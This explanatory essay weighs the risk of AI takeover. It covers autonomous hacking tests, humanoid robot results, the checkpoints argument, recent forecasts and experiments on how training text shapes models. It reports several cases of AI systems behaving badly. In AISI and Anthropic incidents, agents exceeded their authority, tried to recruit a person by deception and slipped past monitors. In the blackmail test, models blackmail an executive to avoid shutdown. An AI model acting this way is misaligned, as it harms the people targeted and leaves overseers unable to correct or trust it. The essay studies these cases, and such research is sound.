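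GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, and the median cost was $168, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). After the result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

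Three conditions limit what we can conclude from the test. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start, and no security team was watching the network. The disabled safeguards matter a good deal when judging what a criminal could do with only the public version, but less when judging takeover scenarios, because developers and testers run models without safeguards. The incidents of 2026 happened in such settings. The extra access is a real weakness of the test, since an outside attacker would have to gain it first.

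Zero Energy's most important limitation is that it had no human defenders. It measured whether a model can find its way through a well-built but passive system. To overcome human opposition, a model would also have to beat people who notice the intrusion, disconnect machines, change passwords and call for help.

AI systems achieve less in tests on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of the company's easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges.

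By late 2026, AI systems could do alone, in hours and for the price of a hotel room, work they had recently failed at. They still failed at the hardest attacks, and a takeover would require much more than breaking in. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which is long by the standards of earlier models, but a takeover would have to survive months of hostile attention from governments. No test has come close to measuring whether an AI system could do that, and it is hard to see how a safe test could.

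### Robots

Skynet had its own factories and soldiers. Real robots improved quickly in 2026, but from a low base. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented a Google DeepMind model that controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips". In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the model's successor, which turns images and spoken or written instructions into movements.

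Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while a separate model kept track of the job. DeepMind reported a 96% success rate. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), points out that this was a proof of concept and that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, the task length or the line speed.

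Results on other tasks vary widely. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 lists several results for the November model in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), and Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives figures for the July model when it used hands with several fingers. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI systems, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

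| Task | Model | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting car parts on a production line | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 96% | 凤凰网 |
| Closing a toolbox lid | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% (earlier model: 0%) | 智东西 |
| Taking down a hanging cup | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% (earlier model: 29%) | 智东西 |
| Brushing rubbish into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% (earlier model: 0%) | 智东西 |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 92% | Humanoid.guide |
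| Screwing in a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% | Humanoid.guide |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Gemini Robotics 2 | 44% | Humanoid.guide |
| Ten tasks in simulation | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61% | Artificial Analysis |

A robot that removes a light bulb nine times in ten but installs one only about one time in three isn't ready to maintain a power station. Long jobs are harder still. If a job has twenty steps, each with a 96% chance of success, and one failure ruins it, a robot completes it about 44% of the time. At 61% a step, it would complete even a five-step job only about 8% of the time. Real robots can often retry, so these figures underestimate their success at sorting brackets, though perhaps not at work on high-voltage equipment.

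The number of robots alone wouldn't make a takeover much easier either. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, but most are arms that stand in one place and repeat a motion. An AI system that seized all of them could stop production at many factories, but it would still need people to supply the robots with parts.

A takeover with robots alone is therefore out of reach for now. An AI system could instead use human helpers, but there is little evidence about how well that would work. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 tried to recruit a person by deception, and that person refused. One failed attempt is weak evidence of what a more persuasive system, or one that paid people, could achieve. AI systems also get a lot of help they don't ask for. Companies build data centres, connect them to power stations and give AI agents access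 to their networks because they expect to profit. Governments still decide whether to give such systems control of weapons.

### The checkpoints argument

Dependence on people is the basis of a well-known argument that humanity would stay in control. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema magazine from 2023, assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, meaning an AI system better than people at almost any cognitive task. They think extinction would still be very unlikely. Their reasoning comes to this:

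1. AI systems can't run without electricity, chips, data centres, cables and repairs.
2. People provide all of these, and will go on doing so until machines can do the mining, shipping, manufacturing and construction by themselves.
3. Full automation of that kind requires great advances in robotics, and it would come in large steps that people can see.
4. People can intervene at each step.
5. So people can stop the danger before it becomes real.

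Richards and colleagues call the steps checkpoints. They add that a superintelligent system would recognise its dependence and try to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen.

The robot results support the first two premises. They also partly support the forecast behind the third, that robotics would not keep pace with software. But results on one task jumped from 0% to 93% within a single generation of models, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on that forecast.

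Even so, the argument works better against extinction, its target, than against takeover. A system that needs people has a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them free. Rulers have always depended on their subjects to grow food. In *Colossus*, the computer needs human technicians and gets them by threatening cities. People may also come to depend on the AI systems in turn. If hospitals, banks and power grids can no longer function without them, people may find that intervening would do more harm than they are willing to accept.

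Swoboda and colleagues make a version of this last point, dividing the checkpoints into those before a superintelligence exists and those after. They argue that the later ones would probably fail. The system could make money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, break into networks instead of waiting for access, and keep copies of itself in many places. It could also become so embedded in critical systems that switching it off would badly disrupt society. None of these routes requires a robot. They think Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, underestimated the problem when he suggested in 2016 that people would notice and turn the computers off.

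Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer was "don't build one". Following it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people will do either. New abilities have appeared in models without warning, and methods for looking inside a model can produce plausible but misleading explanations. As for agreement, they note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

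A defender of the checkpoints has a good answer to the first half of this reply. Swoboda and colleagues adopt Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning. A system defined this way will beat any obstacle people set up, so the conclusion follows mostly from the definition. It is more useful to ask what a real system could do before reaching that level, with limited skill and many chances of exposure. Hacking can open a network, but it can't replace a burnt-out electrical transformer. Copies of a large model need data centres, and people own those and pay the electricity bills. Money buys services only while banks and sellers cooperate. A system good enough to try a takeover but not to succeed would alert everybody, and the next one would face much stronger defences.

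This answer is persuasive about a sudden takeover by any system like those of 2026, but less persuasive about a slow one, because premise 4 is only that people can intervene, and the conclusion requires that they do. Each step towards automation will look attractive to whoever takes it, just as giving Skynet control of the missiles looked sensible after years of faultless flying. Many companies have business plans to bring about the fully automated economy that Richards and colleagues treat as a distant warning sign.

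Richards and colleagues also consider the worry that a system might manipulate people into doing its physical work. They propose countering the manipulation that already exists, through public education and tools like those used against phishing. That would probably help against crude deception of the kind AISI saw, but it is unknown whether it would help against a system much more persuasive than any human scammer. They accept that studying such tactics could suggest further research. They oppose making research on existential risk a global priority, but they don't want it to stop.

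### Whether people noticed in time

The incidents of 2026 were also a small test of people's ability to correct AI systems, and the results were mixed. AISI responded well once it knew about the problem. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and within about an hour it had ended every run and isolated the machines. The project's maintainer had refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code had opened it only in a protected environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

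But the agent's activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed for watching the exercise in real time, and its staff caught the problem through general network security. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

Anthropic took longer, and didn't find the January 2026 incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious. This is reassuring about how many incidents had gone unnoticed, but it doesn't give a rate, because the search deliberately included many records from unrelated kinds of work.

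Anthropic had no warning from its pre-release tests either. Its staff had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. People may fail to recognise a dangerous system in advance because testers look only for the problems they have thought of.

The company has since built monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and it reports that these reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another new monitor reads a model's reasoning afterwards, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's incorrect claim that everything was simulated.

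None of these systems is known to have resisted correction, but only AISI tried to stop any of them while they were running, and ordinary means were enough. Anthropic found its four incidents in stored records after the runs had ended. In every case the failure was that people did not notice, and this lasted from days to months in organisations that study this danger professionally. On the fourth condition, the evidence shows that people can fail badly at noticing a problem, but there is still no example of people noticing one and being unable to stop the system.

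### Official assessments

In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report*, by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that current AI systems lacked the capabilities that loss of control would require. It added that the systems were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. The report expressed more concern than the AAAI panel did in 2009, though it also placed the danger in the future.

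It predates the incidents of July and the network attacks of December. After its own incident, AISI wrote that deception in pursuit of a goal had until recently been "largely theoretical", and that the behaviour it saw was "possible, sustained, and new". It warned that harm may come from capable agents exceeding their authority inside laboratories, as well as from people misusing public models. AISI did not claim that its agents had come close to escaping control. It said it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not yet tell how likely they were elsewhere.

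## Allow for what the stories do to people and to AI models

Stories about robot uprisings are not evidence that one will happen, but they may change how likely or how distant people think a takeover is, and so how much research they are willing to fund. AI models also learn from text that includes these stories, and may pick up from them how an AI is expected to act, which could affect how the models behave.

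### Films and public opinion

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of scaring the public with science fiction. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this claim in a survey experiment published in 2018, which they summarised for the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of them about killer robots. Half the sample answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they had the films in mind, and the other half answered it afterwards.

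Neither this reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect on opinion across the whole sample. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, but the reminder strengthened opposition only among the keenest fans. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

The experiment is good evidence that the campaigners' label doesn't create the opposition, but weaker evidence about the effect of the films. Fans may differ from other people in many ways besides what they watch, and a reminder just before a question can't measure the effect of stories that both halves of the sample had known for decades. Measuring that would require people who had never come across such stories, and few are left. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," a student in Budapest told Vicsek and Pinter (2026),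 in *Envisioning AI futures*.

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students from outside science and technology, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after the release of ChatGPT. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting. Most of the students thought the films exaggerated a real problem, and they typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. They described disasters more easily than good futures, for which they had few stories to draw on. The later group relied less on films and more on their own experience with AI.

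*Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports a survey of 1,078 people in the UK on eight common narratives about AI. One of these, called "Uprising", was familiar to 44% and worried 45%, while 30% thought it likely to come true and 16% thought it unlikely. But respondents read only that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", and someone could agree with that and still expect the computers to be obedient. Of the 622 people who explained AI in their own words, 25% mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Cave and colleagues worry that picturing AI as a robot draws attention to machines with guns and away from biased algorithms. Their survey can't show whether people got that picture from films.

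The literature review *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction* also finds that the effect on lay people is complex and depends strongly on context. Contrary to the usual complaint, Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble film plots. They infer this from the interviews and did not measure it. If they are right, the films have made Lin's case for waiting easier to accept, by making takeover seem like something for the next century or the one after.

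How distant a risk feels is a poor guide to how distant it is, because a story can change the feeling. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports that personalised "what if" stories, which people wrote with an AI, made distant policy risks feel close. In focus groups for Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), respondents stopped finding catastrophic risks implausible once they heard about a real incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

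Stories can also raise concern about events that have never happened. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people each read a short story about one AI risk, such as facial recognition bias or chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, but stories about an individual victim raised it more than stories with statistics. The most compelling story was about the victim of a hypothetical nerve agent designed by AI. Stories about facial recognition bias, which is a documented problem, were less compelling, so the strength of readers' reactions was a bad measure of how well established a harm was.

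Stories affect policymakers too. In late 2021 researchers emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators, offering information about AI and a webinar, and randomly varied whether the message emphasised a story. They concluded, in LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), that such stories mattered as much as expert information. A vivid film plot or a vivid story about a surgical robot could therefore win a legislator's attention whether or not it deserved it.

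### Stories as a way of finding harms

Stories are more useful for thinking of possible harms than for judging how likely those harms are. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, divided 45 people, most with technical backgrounds, into three groups of 15. Each person described good and bad uses of a health product, such as a system that listens constantly to older people with dementia. One group went straight to the task. Another first read two stories, one in which the product helped somebody and one in which it did harm. The last group also discussed such stories with AI characters playing experts.

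Zhao and colleagues sorted the harms into 17 types and measured their diversity with Shannon entropy. If pᵢ is the share of answers that fall into type i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

H is 0 if all the answers are about the same type of harm, and about 4.09 if they are spread evenly over all 17 types. It was 2.33 for the group without stories, 2.93 for the group that read them and 3.70 for the group that also discussed them. These values are equivalent to an even spread over about 5, 8 and 13 types (2 to the power of H). Without stories, 79% of the answers were about health and well-being, loss of a service, or privacy. Only the discussion group mentioned cultural harms, political harms and violence that the technology makes easier.

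This is a large difference, but the study was small, and the two people who coded the harms agreed only moderately. The discussion group also had longer sessions and received hints and follow-up questions, so its score can't be attributed to stories alone. And a wider range of harms is not necessarily more accurate, because entropy rises just as much if people name harms that will never happen.

For takeover, a story might remind engineers to check whether an agent could read the emails of the people who plan to replace it.

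### How a model could learn a role

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of human writing. If the text is a story in which astronauts discuss disconnecting the ship's computer, the model can predict it better if it has learned what computers do in such stories. In a later stage, called post-training, developers train the model on conversations and tasks so that it behaves like a helpful assistant.

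The assistant that a language model is trained to play is an AI, and much of the model's training text about AIs concerns fictional machines like HAL and Skynet. If post-training doesn't cover a situation, the model may do what an AI in one of those stories would do next. The AI researcher Alex Turner called this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025.

Researchers who worry about takeover have published many detailed accounts of how a system might deceive its overseers or avoid being switched off, and models learn from those as well as from fiction.

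### The blackmail test

In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published tests for what they called agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent deliberately takes a harmful action to serve its goal. In the best-known test, the model handles email at a fictional company, with instructions to serve American interests. It reads that an executive called Kyle is about to shut it down and replace it with a system with different goals. Other emails reveal that Kyle is having an affair, though nobody tells the model to use this information.

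Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These figures don't estimate how often an AI would blackmail somebody in a real office, because Lynch and colleagues built the scene to leave few other options. They acknowledged that putting so much important information close together might have made blackmail look like the obvious next step in the plot.

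*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of models that chose blackmail. One model's reasoning was that its goal is to serve American interests and that being decommissioned "would end my ability to do so". This is the argument from instrumental goals, applied to American interests instead of parcels. The model may have worked it out from the situation or repeated an argument that appeared many times in its training data.

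### Changing what a model reads

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects a model's behaviour by training four models that differed only in that text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from the same text after a filter had removed most material about AI, including villains such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and plot summaries.

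Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from. They had written the artificial documents to match 2,671 of these scenarios, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread. The percentages show how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

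| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the questions without matching documents. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them raised the rate of misaligned choices only from 45% to 51%, and only on the questions they matched. Both rates are close to the 50% that random answers would produce. The models may not have been guessing, since they could have had firm but opposite preferences on different questions. But rates this close to chance are a reason not to describe the model with added bad examples as having learned to be a villain.

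The filtered model's result is better evidence that existing text does some harm, but it doesn't isolate the effect of films, because the filter removed news and research about AI along with the fiction.

All four models then went through the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text (9% of the time compared with 34%). The model trained with added bad examples also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to target. When they added the bad examples near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

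These results come from two-choice questions, and a small model's correct answers don't show what a capable agent would do with an email account. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, using about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

### Anthropic's stories about good AIs

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic worked with larger models and used the blackmail test itself. They took models that had not yet been post-trained and trained them on two kinds of artificial text: documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have, and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. About 12,000 of the stories showed characters coping with difficult conversations, setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, and narrated the characters' thoughts. The stories were not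 written about blackmail. Training on a large set of both kinds of text reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of their explanation than for others. They think Claude 4 models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining because their safety training was almost entirely chat, with hardly any tool use. A variant of the tests about sabotaging cancer research supports this, since Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training had become attached to one character. The improvement from the stories also fits their explanation.

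Kutasov and colleagues doubt that some other part of Anthropic's training caused the behaviour, partly because even a model without the extra documents improved during reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the behaviour they want. But those runs used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the researchers can't rule out a contribution from training on other tasks, such as coding.

The link to science fiction is a hypothesis. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction stories, but none of their experiments isolates the effect of those stories. Stories in which AIs behave well could lower the blackmail rate even if science fiction hadn't raised it. The test also resembles an office thriller at least as much as *The Terminator*, and the models were trained on many accounts of people who used underhanded tactics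 to keep their jobs.

It is also unclear which feature of the new stories helped. Kutasov and colleagues think the emphasis on psychological health mattered, but they say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work. Tice and colleagues got negative results when they used stories alone, including public-domain novels rewritten to give characters such as Huckleberry Finn a loyal AI companion. Much of the text in those stories was plot and setting, and they resembled the test questions less than the documents that worked did. The two groups used different models, stories and tests, any of which could explain why their results differ.

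### Imitation and real harm

A model that blackmails Kyle only because it is playing the villain in a familiar script could still do harm, because a model with access to an email account can send real messages. In one version of the test, Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 state whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it judged the situation real, and in 6.5% of those in which it judged it a test. A model's statements about its beliefs are imperfect evidence, as Anthropic found with its security incidents in 2026. Still, the difference is evidence against the idea that the model blackmailed Kyle because it knew he was fictional.

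Imitation is reassuring in one respect, because a role depends on cues such as a name and a plot and may end when the scene does. The blackmail test provides no evidence of the lasting aims that a takeover would require.

The source of the behaviour makes no difference to Kyle, or to a company deciding whether to give a model access to its executives' email, because a system that can act is dangerous whether it copies Skynet or reasons its way to the same plan. But the source matters to anyone trying to predict the behaviour. A system that weighs outcomes should resist shutdown when its chance of success is high and comply when it is low, as in the parcel example, whatever its name is. An imitator should respond more to the name and the plot than to the odds. The effect of the name therefore suggests imitation, but the rate was still quite high when the AI was called Claude. Researchers could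 learn more by varying the odds and the story cues separately within the same scenario.

The reason a model misbehaves also affects the choice of remedy. Better examples should help if the model is imitating stories, but if it is pursuing a goal, they may teach it to behave well only in situations it recognises. Success on a narrow test can be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios similar to the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

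Training worked better when it explained the reasons for good behaviour. In one experiment, examples of a model declining to misbehave lowered the average rate of misbehaviour over three tests from 22% to 15%, while examples that also included ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and improved behaviour more broadly.

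Even that has limits. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, and Anthropic used its new methods on every later production model up to the study in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 still attacked a real company, believing it was part of an exercise. The blackmail test could not have revealed this failure because it was of a different kind.

### The stories as a subject of research

In 2010 Lin objected to spending much effort on machines that might never exist. The experiments on training text measure how takeover stories, among other texts, affect systems that already exist, so they would be worth running even if takeover were centuries away or impossible.

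These results also give people who study takeover a reason to consider the effects of their own writing, because a paper explaining how an AI could escape control may become training text for the next model. But the results don't support keeping quiet, since Tice and colleagues got much better scores by adding good examples than by removing discussion of AI. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. Tice and colleagues make a possible exception for detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model infer when somebody is watching.

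Research on people could become more experimental too. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose simulating future technologies, assigning participants to controlled versions and measuring how they behave (*The Science Fiction Science Method*). They think scientists have avoided such work because its validity is so open to challenge. This problem is especially serious for takeover, since nobody can check whether people in a simulation behave as they would in the real event.

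The claim that science fiction influences AI models is easier to test. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text without the fiction about AI, then give both the blackmail test. Neither Tice and colleagues nor Kutasov and colleagues did this, so it remains a guess that films like *The Terminator* taught AI models to resist being switched off.

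## Estimate how far off it is

Lin's 2010 case for waiting depended on the word "distant", but he gave no date. Nobody knows the date, so a careful estimate spreads the probability over many years, with perhaps a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a much later year, called the median. People usually quote only the median, which leaves out how soon the event might happen.

In the largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2027, four years away, and a 50% chance by 2047, 24 years away. A town with a 10% chance of a flood within four years wouldn't call the danger distant because the median date was 24 years off. Reaching the end of 2027 without such machines wouldn't refute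 the forecast, since it gave that outcome a 90% chance. The forecast would still imply a 44% chance by 2047, because (50 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 0.44.

Combined figures can also hide disagreement. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. An average of 10% by 2027 could mean everyone put the probability at 10%, or that one researcher in ten was certain and the rest ruled it out. Both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement, as Adamczewski notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024).

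A third figure, the 2027 date in *AI 2027*, causes more confusion. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives that year. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year comes before its median.

### Expectations around 2010

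Roboticists' estimates have differed by centuries. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University wrote in 2009 that the computers inside robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba, wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

In January 2011, about two weeks after Lin's interview, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford. The median answers were a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. People who attend such a conference may expect it sooner than most people do. Still, "distant" was a fair description of the 2050 date but a poor one of 2028, which was only 17 years away.

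The best-known statement of the sceptical view came in 2015 from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is reasonable in that a problem is hard to work on before anyone knows what form it will take. But it also assumes that the problem is far off and would develop slowly. Settlers would take generations to fill Mars and could track their numbers, whereas AI systems might improve quickly and people might misjudge how capable they were. Ng gave no probability for either assumption.

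In 2014, Stanford accepted Horvitz's proposal for a century-long follow-up to the AAAI panel of 2008–09, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Its first report, in 2016, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". That was correct about 2016, but "not imminent" is a much weaker claim than "distant", and the report gave no range of dates for when such a threat might arise.

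### What the surveys asked

The large surveys of researchers are now historical evidence, because respondents answered before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the earliest, from 2012–13. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports another, from 2019. Grace and her colleagues ran the rest.

| Survey | Respondents | What the machines can do | Even chance by |
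|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| Grace, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| Grace, 2022 | 738 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |

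The dates aren't fully comparable. Doing most professions as well as a typical person is easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than people can, so the move from the 2040s to 2061 doesn't prove that researchers had become more pessimistic. The later surveys also covered researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, while Müller and Bostrom surveyed the most-cited AI researchers and participants at smaller specialist meetings.

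Small changes in wording moved the answers by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, the median wait was 17 years. When they asked others for the chance by a fixed year, it was 34. They also asked a separate group when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the even chance came in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much, and people can cite the survey in support of either one.

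Surveys can also attract unrepresentative respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, so wording is probably the bigger problem in their survey.

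Opinion moved unevenly, and sometimes towards later dates. When Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, the group's combined median had moved from 2062 to 2076. The survey median moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT.

### How recent forecasts fared

The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, by 2030. Critics accused him of believing company hype. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares his and other people's forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and finds that most predicted slower progress than occurred.

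| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
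| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. The last forecast in the table is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, and it was off by 28 years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He thinks he was wrong partly because he expected the fast progress of 2024 to slow back towards the older trend.

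By his account, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took six to eighteen months. *AI 2027*, which many readers had considered extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the speed in its story.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) makes the optimists look less accurate. In September 2026 it listed five settled predictions, and only one had come true, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Five predictions chosen because they were high-profile aren't a representative sample. The two records also conflict less than they seem to, because a prediction that comes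 true a year late counts as a failure on a pass-or-fail list but as a near miss by Todd's measure.

The researchers had also been too optimistic before. In 2016 they estimated dates for 18 specific tasks, and by 2023 their successors had moved 15 of those dates later. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

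### The newest forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al., 2025) describes a standing panel of experts questioned by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September 2026, less than a year after the paper appeared. Nearly all the panel's forecasts were for much less progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting.

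The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI outperforming any human software engineer and developing new cures for cancer. The average expert gave a 28% chance of slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant. Both figures may be unreliable, because a reader objected that the announcement misreports the answers to this question.

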